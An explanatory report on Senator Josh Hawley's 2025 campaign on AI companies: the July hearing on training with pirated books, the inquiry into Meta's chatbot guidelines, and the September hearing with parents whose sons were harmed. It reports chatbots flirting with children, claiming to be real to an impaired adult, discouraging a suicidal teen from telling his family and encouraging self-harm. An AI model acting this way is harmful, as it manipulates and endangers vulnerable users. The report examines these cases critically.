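# Josh Hawley's 2025 campaign on AI chatbots and children

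## Hawley's subcommittee and the July 2025 hearing on pirated books

Josh Hawley, a Republican and former state attorney general, has represented Missouri in the US Senate since 2019. His 2025 campaign against large artificial intelligence companies came to center on children and AI chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT or Meta AI that compose their own replies to open-ended input in ordinary language. The campaign's first big hearing, in July, was about pirated books. In August he opened an inquiry into Meta's chatbot rules, and in October he introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to keep minors away from chatbots that act as companions.

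Hawley campaigned through the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which he chairs. A Senate subcommittee can hold hearings, question witnesses under oath, ask companies for documents and seek subpoenas. It cannot prosecute anyone or impose a fine. The Justice Department brings criminal charges, and the courts award damages.

Hawley explained his opposition to the companies at the hearing, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026). He said that Big Tech firms break the law and count on lobbyists and lawyers to fix things later, and that they "care about power and they care about money." He described their warnings about losing to China as a request for cash and a license to steal. He also said he supported innovation and the free market, so long as the companies respected ordinary citizens' rights. A similar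 distrust lay behind his stand on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. He opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House had put into a budget bill, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

### From shadow library to training data

The July 16 hearing concerned what Hawley called "the largest intellectual property theft in American history." Only three senators attended: Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat Richard Durbin, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat. None of the five witnesses represented an AI company, although one law professor defended much of the industry's legal position.

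The alleged theft starts at a shadow library, a website that offers pirated copies of books and papers for download. Library Genesis, or LibGen, is one of the best known, and Anna's Archive gathers the contents of several. Their collections are so large that companies downloaded them by torrenting, in which software collects small pieces of each file from many other computers that hold a copy, then reassembles them. By default, the software also sends pieces to other users, both during the download ("leeching") and after it ("seeding"). This uploading matters legally because copyright covers distributing a work separately from copying it.

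A downloaded book is then copied again for training. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the process at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Engineers picked books from a central store and made working copies. They removed headers, page numbers and other clutter, then converted the text into number sequences called tokens. They copied these repeatedly as the model learned the statistical relations between word fragments. Developers value books for training because they are long, coherent and well edited.

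The fullest account of Meta's conduct came from Maxwell Pritt, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. He represents authors who are suing the company, so his testimony gave the plaintiffs' reading of the evidence, and many of his citations were to their own briefs. In *Testimony of Maxwell V. Pritt* (2025), he alleged that Meta downloaded 2.2 million books from LibGen in a trial run that its lawyers approved in October 2022. He alleged that between April and July 2024 it downloaded another 134 terabytes through Anna's Archive and uploaded more than 40 terabytes to third parties. At the hearing he put the total at well over 200 terabytes. He said the material included at least 12 books by members of the subcommittee, three of them by Hawley.

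Hawley displayed Meta employees' messages on posters. One researcher had written that pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold." Another thought that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right." A third explained that the team was avoiding Facebook's own servers so that nobody could trace the uploads back to them. The messages are real exhibits, but Hawley sometimes interpreted them loosely. He took an engineer's phrase about "not letting the bad guys win" to refer to China, and Pritt told him that the bad guys were probably OpenAI and other competitors. Hawley also said that Meta had trained its model to lie to users about its training data, a charge that does not appear in Pritt's testimony.

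Pritt alleged that Meta discussed a licensing budget of up to $200 million, told its negotiators to stop in April 2023, and turned to LibGen after the question was escalated to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Pritt (2025) said in *Written Answers to Questions for the Record* that half of that budget was for books. He also described a "gap approach," in which Meta would pirate what it could and license only the rest.

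Much of Pritt's outline also appears in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in the authors' case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Neither side disputed that Meta torrented both collections, and Chhabria recorded that the matter was escalated to Zuckerberg before Meta decided to use LibGen. He also gave a less sinister account of the failed licensing talks. Publishers mostly did not hold the rights to license books for AI training, which belonged to individual authors, and no organization existed to sell those rights collectively. Some publishers ignored Meta's approaches, and only one named a price. The parties did dispute the uploading. A Meta engineer had written a script to stop seeding, though apparently not leeching, and Meta argued that even if it had uploaded some data, nothing showed that the data included the plaintiffs'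 books.

### Two rulings in one week

Whether any of this broke the law depends largely on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Congress listed four factors for judges to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the copier took
4. the effect on the market for the work

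Under the first factor, courts mainly ask whether a use is "transformative," meaning it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. The party claiming fair use has the burden of proof.

Two judges of the same federal court in California had applied this test to AI training three weeks before the hearing. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, Alsup ruled on June 23 that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. He ruled that buying print books, cutting off their bindings and scanning them was also fair, because each scan only replaced a paper copy. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and meant to keep them indefinitely, including books it had decided not to train on. Alsup held that building this permanent library was a separate use and was not fair. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025)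 quotes his observation that not every copy was "even necessary nor used for training LLMs," the large language models behind chatbots.

Chhabria ruled two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by thirteen authors including the comedian Sarah Silverman. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but he declined to judge the downloads separately, because Meta had downloaded the books to train its Llama models and the downloading shared that purpose. He wrote that calling the downloading piracy and therefore unfair begs the question, because whether a copy is unlawful depends on whether it is fair use. The judges differed partly on the law and partly because Anthropic kept a general library, while the record showed no such library at Meta.

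Meta won because the authors failed to prove market harm, the fourth fair use factor and the one Chhabria considers most important. They offered two main theories. The first was that Llama could reproduce their text, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. The second was that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training, but Chhabria held that the law does not reserve that market for them. He thought a third theory, "market dilution," might well have succeeded. Under this theory, a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones and so weaken the incentive to write. The authors barely argued it and brought no evidence that Llama could write such books, that these would compete with their own, that sales had suffered, or that training on copyrighted books made the threat worse.

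The ruling bound only the thirteen plaintiffs. Chhabria wrote that in most cases, training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal. He did not decide whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books while torrenting them, because neither side had asked him to.

### The argument in the hearing room

Edward Lee of Santa Clara University argued for fair use more carefully than Hawley's summaries suggest. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Lee (2025) traced large-scale training to university researchers, who found that models improved with bigger and more varied datasets. He argued that a model that turns books into a tool for translation or research, without reproducing the books for users, resembles other technologies that courts have allowed, such as Google's searchable book database. He acknowledged that a model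 that routinely regurgitated protected text might not qualify as fair use.

Pirated sources are the hard part of Lee's case, and he relied on the text of the statute to defend their use. Several other exceptions in copyright law require a "lawfully made" copy, but the fair use section does not, and Lee reads the omission as deliberate. He also argued that a flat ban on pirated sources would help the richest companies, since they can afford to buy and scan millions of books while small firms and independent researchers cannot. He rejected the theory of market dilution as well, arguing that nobody owns the romance novel as a genre, so a new romance that copies no protected expression should not count as harm to existing ones. With more than forty suits pending, he advised Congress to wait.

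Bhamati Viswanathan of New England Law in Boston saw "a crime compounding a crime," in which the shadow library steals the book and the AI company then takes the stolen copy. *Statement of Bhamati Viswanathan* (2025) argues that the second step may itself be criminal. Criminal infringement must be willful and for commercial gain. The gain is clear, and in her view the employees' messages show the willfulness. Lee replied that willfulness means knowing the copying is illegal, and that no court had settled whether downloading from a pirate site to train a model is illegal. Chhabria had seen the same messages, along with advice from Meta's lawyers, and had refused to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice used to further a crime. That is a serious obstacle to the prosecution suggested by the hearing's title. The engineers' unease shows that they saw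 a risk, but it does not prove that the company knew it was breaking the law.

Viswanathan's argument about the shadow libraries themselves was stronger. Chhabria had said that it would count against Meta if its downloads had helped sustain these sites, but that the authors had produced no evidence that they had. Viswanathan pointed out that Anna's Archive openly offers AI companies access in return for donations or data. Pritt quoted the site's claim that shadow libraries were dying until AI came along. The site's advertising does not prove that Meta gave it anything, but it suggests where a better-prepared plaintiff might look for evidence.

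The economic argument came from Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, who has studied digital piracy for 25 years. Smith (2025), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Michael D. Smith*, reported that peer-reviewed research finds that piracy reduces creators' income and investment in new work, and that enforcement can reverse the damage. He also cited more than 70 licensing deals between AI companies and rightsholders as evidence that a market can work. He said the fair use defense itself is one obstacle, and quoted a Meta employee's worry that paying for even "one single book" would undercut the company's plan to rely on it. But the older research concerns people who download a song or film instead of buying it, and Smith was extending it to a different kind of use. His licensing deals also best illustrate the loss of license fees for training, a harm that Chhabria refused to count. Still,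 the judge supported Smith's view that a market can work when he wrote that it was "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology, since companies would pay.

David Baldacci, a thriller writer with 60 novels, told the senators that his son had asked ChatGPT for a plot in his father's style. In about five seconds it produced three pages with Baldacci's plot lines, twists and character names. He said he felt as if someone had "backed up a truck to my imagination." He had since learned that a database used in a class action listed at least 44 of his novels. Lee answered that if copying Baldacci is that easy, the output should be included in a complaint, since neither California judge had seen infringing output. Copyright does not protect style alone. But Baldacci's larger fear, of cheap books that read like his, is close to the dilution theory, and Chhabria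 included spy novels among his examples of markets at risk.

Hawley's sharpest exchange was with Lee, who had said that American leadership in AI served the national interest. Hawley asked whether Baldacci was not a citizen of the United States, and whether the benefit was not really going to certain corporations. Lee conceded to Durbin that the companies would gain most directly, but said the country would gain too. Hawley did not accept that, and concluded, "If this isn't infringement, Congress needs to do something."

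### The bill and the two cases

Five days later, on July 21, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat on the subcommittee, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. It would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without express prior consent. The central question in such a suit would be whether the person had agreed, making it much easier to win than the authors' case against Meta. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which took no vote on it in 2025.

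Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) reported that Alsup had ordered a trial in *Bartz* over the pirated library, but by the time IAPP's *Fair use or free ride* appeared, Anthropic had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval in September 2025. The payment was for the pirated copies, and his finding that training itself was fair use still stood. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review either part of his decision in that case. In *Kadrey*, the June ruling left in place the authors' claim that Meta had distributed their books while torrenting them. Even Lee had told Hawley that this part of Meta's conduct "may well be infringement and not fair use."

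## The investigation of Meta's chatbot guidelines

Hawley's inquiry into chatbots and children began with a Reuters report published on August 14, 2025, *Meta's AI Rules Have Let Bots Hold 'Sensual' Chats with Kids*. In it, the technology reporter Jeff Horwitz described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which covered the company's general assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Horwitz and a colleague later won a Pulitzer Prize for their coverage of Meta. The citation, in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, mentions the company's willingness to expose children to "AI manipulation."

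### What the rules allowed

When building and training the chatbots, Meta's employees and contractors used the standards to judge whether a reply to a given prompt was acceptable. Under the standards, an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz explained that Meta would not adjust the model to prevent a reply that counted as acceptable. On that account, the standards gave trainers no reason to stop chatbots from flirting with children, although they did not direct anyone to make chatbots do so.

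Under the guidelines, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness." In one example, a user described taking off a shirt and gave their age as eight. The reply listed as acceptable called the child's body "a work of art" and every inch of it "a masterpiece."

The guidelines did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. As Horwitz quoted it, this limit did not protect anyone aged 13 to 17, the minors whom Meta officially admits to its platforms. The guidelines also made it unacceptable to "describe sexual actions to a child when roleplaying," according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

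The standards also covered subjects other than children. They prohibited hate speech but made an exception that let Meta AI write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people." The assistant could also produce an article falsely alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia if it labeled the claim untrue. The standards allowed an image of an elderly person being punched, but not gore or death. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Horwitz that a company that produces troubling material itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it. The legal consequences of that difference were not yet settled.

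### What the chatbots did

Horwitz's report on the standards showed what Meta was prepared to tolerate, but it did not document a chatbot sending the "masterpiece" reply to a real eight-year-old. Horwitz cited earlier articles as evidence of how the chatbots actually behaved with minors. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and *Fast Company* had found that some of the sexually suggestive characters looked like children.

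The best-documented conversation Reuters published that day involved an adult. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey, had suffered a stroke at 68 and was showing signs of dementia. A Meta chatbot called Billie sent him romantic messages, assured him it was real, and gave him an address in New York. He set out to visit on the evening of March 25, fell, and died of his injuries. Horwitz told Hendrix that flirtation was built into Meta's digital companions and that most conversations drifted toward it unless the user objected. The case is serious evidence of how Meta designed the product, but not of how the chatbots treated children.

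Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies." He said those policies prohibit content that sexualizes children and sexualized roleplay between adults and minors, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. The company had removed the passages about children only after Reuters asked about them earlier in August. It had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to release the updated document.

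According to Horwitz, Meta said its senior policy staff never meant to authorize such conversations. That is hard to reconcile with the standards, which several departments had approved and which included a written explanation of why the reply in the example of the eight-year-old was acceptable. Perhaps nobody senior read that page closely. Only Meta's internal records could resolve the question, and Hawley asked for them the next day.

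### Hawley's letter of August 15

Senator Hawley's office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) contains the full letter, addressed to Zuckerberg. Hawley wrote that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products "enable exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children," and whether the company had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect, and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. He told Meta to preserve all relevant records immediately and to produce the following by September 19:

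1. every draft and final version of the standards, including regional variants and the policies before and after them
2. a list of the products they governed, with enforcement manuals, known gaps, and the controls meant to protect minors, including what happens when a user's age is unknown
3. safety reviews, test reports and incident logs that mention minors, sexual or romantic roleplay, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, along with anything prepared for senior leaders on these risks
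4. drafts and statements about the safety of minors and the limits on medical advice, whether for users, advertisers, app stores, Congress or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
5. records showing who decided to remove or revise the passages, when and why, and what then changed in the products

The third and fifth requests mattered most. Hawley could use incident logs to find out whether the permitted conversations had taken place, and the record of the deletions to test the claim that the passages were a mistake. But he had requested these records by letter rather than by subpoena. A slow or partial answer to a chairman's letter carries no automatic penalty, although destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime.

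Hawley's office headlined its press release as an investigation of Meta "for Training its AI Chatbots to Target Children," but nothing in the Reuters report showed that Meta had set out to do so. The letter was more careful, referring to what the rules "purportedly" permitted. Meta gave the press the same statement it had already given Reuters, according to ARY News' *Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children*.

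### Other senators, the states and the FTC

Four days later, Hawley signed a second letter, from ten senators led by Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republican Katie Britt of Alabama. Senator Schatz's office (2025) published the letter's 11 questions, which Meta was to answer by September 1. The senators asked Meta to commit to preventing romantic relationships between its chatbots and children, and to stop targeting advertisements at minors. They also asked how safety work affected the speed of product launches, citing a Reuters report that Meta's leaders had grown impatient with managers for "moving too cautiously."

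On September 8, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further and urged Zuckerberg to bar minors from Meta's chatbots until the company could show that the chatbots were safe (Markey, 2025). He had made the same request in 2023, but Meta had continued to offer the chatbots to minors. He noted that Meta barred young children from its platforms yet had written rules for how its chatbots should talk to them. He also asked for a copy of the standards and for any research on the chatbots' emotional effects on young users. Meta had ignored his earlier question about such research, and he concluded that it was either hiding results or not doing the research.

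States, unlike senators, could sue. On August 25, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies to demand better protection for children. Werner (2025), in *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, counts their letter among the pressures behind the changes Meta announced at the end of the month.

The FTC opened its own inquiry on September 11. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, make money from them, and limit harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders for a study without first alleging a violation, and companies must answer them, so its inquiry began with more legal force than Hawley's. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a group of senators asked the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, for a briefing by October 31 on how the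 review would handle the particular risks to children.

### From one company to five

On September 18, two days after parents of harmed teenagers testified to the subcommittee, Hawley wrote to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and again to Meta. Each company or its parent had already received an FTC order. His August letter had concerned only Meta's written rules, but *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from his Senate office, shows him accusing the whole industry of building chatbots to hold children's attention whatever the consequences, by imitating friendship and validating their darkest thoughts.

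Hawley (2025) attached an annex of 14 requests to the letter to Meta, with responses due on October 17. He asked for all safety testing on the effects of chatbots on children, and whether anyone had suppressed or delayed such research. He asked which features were meant to increase the time people spend on the product, and how the company had weighed those features against the risks. He also asked about every instance in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to block, content about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or sexual interactions with minors.

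Several of Hawley's requests were for figures that companies rarely publish. He asked for the number of users under 18 on each type of plan and the average hours they spent, with the period from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. counted separately. He also asked how often someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13 and then changed it within an hour to make themselves older. This would give a rough measure of how many children get past an age check that relies on the user's word. The request was limited to users "in the State" but did not name a state.

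Hawley's letter said that more than 70 percent of American children "are now using AI chatbots." That figure closely matches one from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media, whose survey Markey and Schatz had both cited. Markey reported that the survey found 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. The survey did not cover younger children, and the 72 percent includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, so it does not support Hawley's claim.

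### An inquiry without published findings

By December 2026, the subcommittee had published no report or findings and had released none of the documents it requested. There is no public record of a subpoena to any of the five companies, or of how much Character.AI, Google, OpenAI or Snap handed over.

The only account of Meta's response is weak. It comes from Werner, who was writing for BABL AI, a company that sells audits of AI systems. In a November 2025 update to his article, he wrote that Meta had turned over some internal risk assessments, safety reviews and communications with regulators, but had missed the deadline for full compliance. He added that senators considered the response incomplete and that Hawley had raised the possibility of subpoenas. Werner named no source for these claims, and no published statement from Hawley's office confirms them.

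Most of Hawley's original questions therefore remain unanswered. Reuters had already reported which departments approved the standards, but it is still unknown how long the passages were in force, who wrote them, and whether any child received the replies they allowed. Other senators meanwhile kept writing their own letters. In December 2025, a group of them asked eight companies, including Meta, for regular safety disclosures and long-term research into chatbots' psychological effects, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Britt's office.

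### What Meta changed for teenagers

In late August 2025, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm*, 2025). In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, until it had built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use the general assistant. The suspension partly met a request Markey had been making since 2023.

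In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). By October, parents could also see which topics their children raised with Meta AI, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). Showing only the topics protects some of a teenager's privacy, but it would not necessarily reveal whether a chatbot had replied in the way the old standards allowed.

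Meta announced the largest settlement, with 51 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, on August 26, 2026 in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the deal required broad changes to how minors use Instagram and Facebook. Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* valued the deal at $17 billion and reported that, two months later, nearly every state attorney general was asking Congress for further legislation.

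Hawley's influence on Meta's changes is difficult to isolate. Meta removed the offending passages in response to a reporter's questions, before Hawley wrote his first letter. By the time it retrained its chatbots, it was also facing complaints from ten senators and 44 attorneys general.

### Google in the classroom

The inquiry's latest known extension concerns schools. On October 21, 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal sent nine questions to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and asked for answers by November 2 (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*). They relied on an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, which found that some students depended on AI emotionally and for their schoolwork, and that Google's own researchers had warned of cognitive and emotional harm to children.

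The fullest account of the letter is *美國參議員質疑 Google 校園 AI 恐影響學童身心發展* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. The senators asked what Google knew about these risks, why it turned on AI features by default on school devices, and how much it spent promoting them to schools. They also asked whether its classroom tools had encouraged harmful behavior or missed signs of suicidal thoughts, and cited a Maryland teenager who had been hospitalized after relying too heavily on Google's AI. The default settings matter because Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's software, make up about 59 percent of devices in American schools. Districts including New York City and Los Angeles had already paused students' use of AI tools.

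Google replied publicly that it develops its products with educators and leaves decisions about using them to teachers and administrators. It said its Gemini chatbot has safeguards against acting like a companion, simulating intimacy or claiming to have needs of its own, and directs users in crisis to professional help. 吳 reports that Google did not address the warnings from its own researchers or its spending on promotion in schools in its reply.

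## The September 2025 hearing with parents

On September 16, 2025, three parents told Hawley's subcommittee what chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI had written to their sons. Seven senators from both parties attended. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) is the official record.

Hawley had asked Zuckerberg to appear or send someone, but nobody from Meta came. Other companies he had invited also declined, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, twice read out her office phone number for the companies' leaders to call, and raised the possibility of a subpoena. Because no company sent a witness, nobody explained the chats or disputed the parents' reading of them.

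### Three families

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, lost her son Sewell Setzer III to suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. Garcia testified that the chatbots drew him into sexual roleplay and posed as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he confided suicidal thoughts, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was not human or that he needed human help. She blamed the chatbots' lifelike mannerisms, the way they mirror and validate a child's emotions, and a memory feature that builds a psychological profile of the user.

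On his last night, Sewell wrote to the character about coming "home" to it, and it encouraged him. Garcia believes it was encouraging him to die. The exchange she quoted does not mention suicide, but he had raised the subject before, and a careful adult would have asked what he meant. Garcia could not read his final messages herself because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets, though her lawyers had read them.

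Matthew Raine's son Adam, from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework, and over about six months, his father said, it became his closest companion. It told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything. When Adam considered leaving a sign of his plans so that his family would stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. Raine believes that a different answer would have saved his son's life.

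Raine blamed a chatbot that was always available and validating, and OpenAI's rush to release GPT-4o, the model Adam used. He said the company had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat its competitors. The family's complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices."

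The most repeated number in the case is 1,275, the number of times ChatGPT mentioned suicide. Fortune (2025) puts Adam's own mentions at 213. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and Raine acknowledged in written testimony that ChatGPT had referred Adam to one a number of times. OpenAI's systems also classed 377 messages as self-harm content. This figure is less famous but more damaging, because it shows that the company's software could recognize the danger, yet the conversations continued.

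The third parent, a mother of four from East Texas, testified as Jane Doe. Her autistic son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months he had panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and began to harm himself. By the time of the hearing he had spent six months in residential treatment. Hawley displayed screenshots in which one character brought up self-harm and others blamed the boy's parents and advised him not to confide in them. Doe said the chatbots also sent him sexual content, turned him against the family's Christian faith, and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

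Doe's evidence on timing is the strongest of the three. She said her son had never harmed himself before, and that his first injuries began at the same time as the chat that introduced the idea. She had set screen limits and parental controls, and he had no social media accounts. She blamed the age rating and the release of an addictive, manipulative product without adequate testing or safeguards.

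When Doe sued, Character.AI argued that her son had agreed at 15 to a contract that required private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. She testified that the company forced the case into arbitration and then refused to take part. It later compelled her son to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of his treatment team. Hawley called the $100 an offer and Doe agreed, but in her opening statement she had described it as a cap. A cap is arguably worse than an offer for other families, because the company could invoke it against anyone who had accepted the same terms.

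Hawley was even less precise when he compared Meta's leaked guidelines with the two Character.AI cases and told the mothers that it was "the same policy." Nobody at the hearing produced a comparable document from Character.AI. The chats may show similar behavior, but they are not evidence that Character.AI's managers had approved it in writing.

### Tests and surveys

Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, described tests his organization had run with Stanford Medicine. Testers opened accounts posing as 14-year-olds and sent chatbots messages about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. Meta AI encouraged disordered eating, and in one exchange it joined in planning a joint suicide. When messages contained obvious references to suicide, only about one conversation in five produced appropriate help. Meta AI also raised these subjects again unprompted in later conversations,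 which suggests that a memory feature meant to make the assistant more personal could keep returning a vulnerable user to the same thoughts.

Meta had already objected to this kind of test. When *The Wall Street Journal* reported on its chatbots' sexual conversations with minors, a spokesman called the use described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical." Testers do choose their messages to find failures, so the one-in-five figure is a poor guide to what an average teenager sees. But safeguards are meant for unusual conversations, and Meta had put the assistant in front of every teenager on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, with no way for parents to turn it off. Torney said that when he shared the findings, only Meta's crisis communications staff got in touch.

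He also testified that three in four teenagers "are already using AI companions." The survey behind this figure was more modest. In April and May 2025, the research organization NORC questioned 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media. The questionnaire described AI companions as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk with at any time, unlike assistants that mostly answer questions. It found:

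| Use of AI companions | Share of teenagers |
|---|---|
| At least once | 72% |
| At least a few times a month | 52% |
| Daily | 13% |

Torney's other figure, that 37 percent of parents know their children use AI, covers all kinds of AI. Katie Britt combined the two figures, as if the 37 percent were the share of parents who knew about AI companions.

The figure of more than 70 percent in Hawley's letters two days later covered all chatbots, not only companions. In a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers that fall, 64 percent said they used chatbots of any kind, and about three in ten used them every day. Hawley's figure is therefore somewhat high even for teenagers.

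### The argument from adolescent development

Mitch Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association, explained why teenagers might be more vulnerable than adults. Around puberty the brain becomes unusually sensitive to social feedback, while the regions that help a person stop and reconsider are still developing. A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything supplies that feedback without limit. Prinstein argued that teenagers learn empathy and compromise from the small conflicts in human friendships. He said the quality of adolescent relationships predicts health, salary and mortality 40 years later, and that every hour with a chatbot takes away from practice with people.

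The research on friendship is older and better established than its application to chatbots. Prinstein told Britt that scientists "need desperately more research" on AI's long-term effects because the technology is new. His argument also assumes that chatbots replace friends, which may be true for some teenagers but not most. In the Common Sense Media survey, 80 percent of those who used companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions. But a third of users had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and the overall figures may not reflect the experience of an isolated boy like Sewell.

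McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and about 93 percent of those users found the advice helpful. The survey did not measure whether the advice was sound or how the users fared afterward. Their satisfaction is poor evidence of safety, because Adam Raine might also have called ChatGPT helpful.

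None of these surveys measured whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. Chat logs are excellent evidence of what a chatbot wrote and, in Doe's case, when, but they cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, because people already in distress may seek one out. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT handled every conversation well, and ChatGPT may have helped others stay alive. To find a rate of harm, researchers would need to follow many teenagers over time and compare similar ones who did and did not use companions.

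No one needs to know how often chatbots cause harm to conclude that a chatbot should not discourage a suicidal boy from alerting his family. The lack of such studies matters more for the broader proposal that Garcia and Torney both made to the senators, which was to keep AI companions away from everyone under 18.

### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

On the day the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI said its newer GPT-5 model was less likely than GPT-4o to flatter users, agree with them too readily, or encourage emotional reliance. It also promised stronger safeguards in long conversations. On the morning of the hearing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a plan for teenagers. ChatGPT would estimate each user's age and treat users as minors when it was unsure. It would not flirt with minors or discuss suicide with them, and OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a minor who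 had suicidal thoughts. Hawley held up the plan and told the room that the companies could not be trusted.

Later that month, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which Raine had called the "very, very minimum." It began using age estimates widely in January 2026 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, five months after Raine had asked it to guarantee the model's safety or pull it. Raine did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either, and he pointed out that ChatGPT already refused to discuss some politically sensitive topics. This is a fair objection to any remedy based only on age, and several of the later lawsuits against OpenAI concern adults.

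Character.AI made a bigger change, announcing on October 29, 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. By then the company faced lawsuits from several families and an FTC inquiry, so the bill was at most one of several reasons for the change.

### The lawsuits

Garcia had sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed. The defendants agreed "in principle" to settle in January 2026, before the case reached a jury, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days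 to finalize the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

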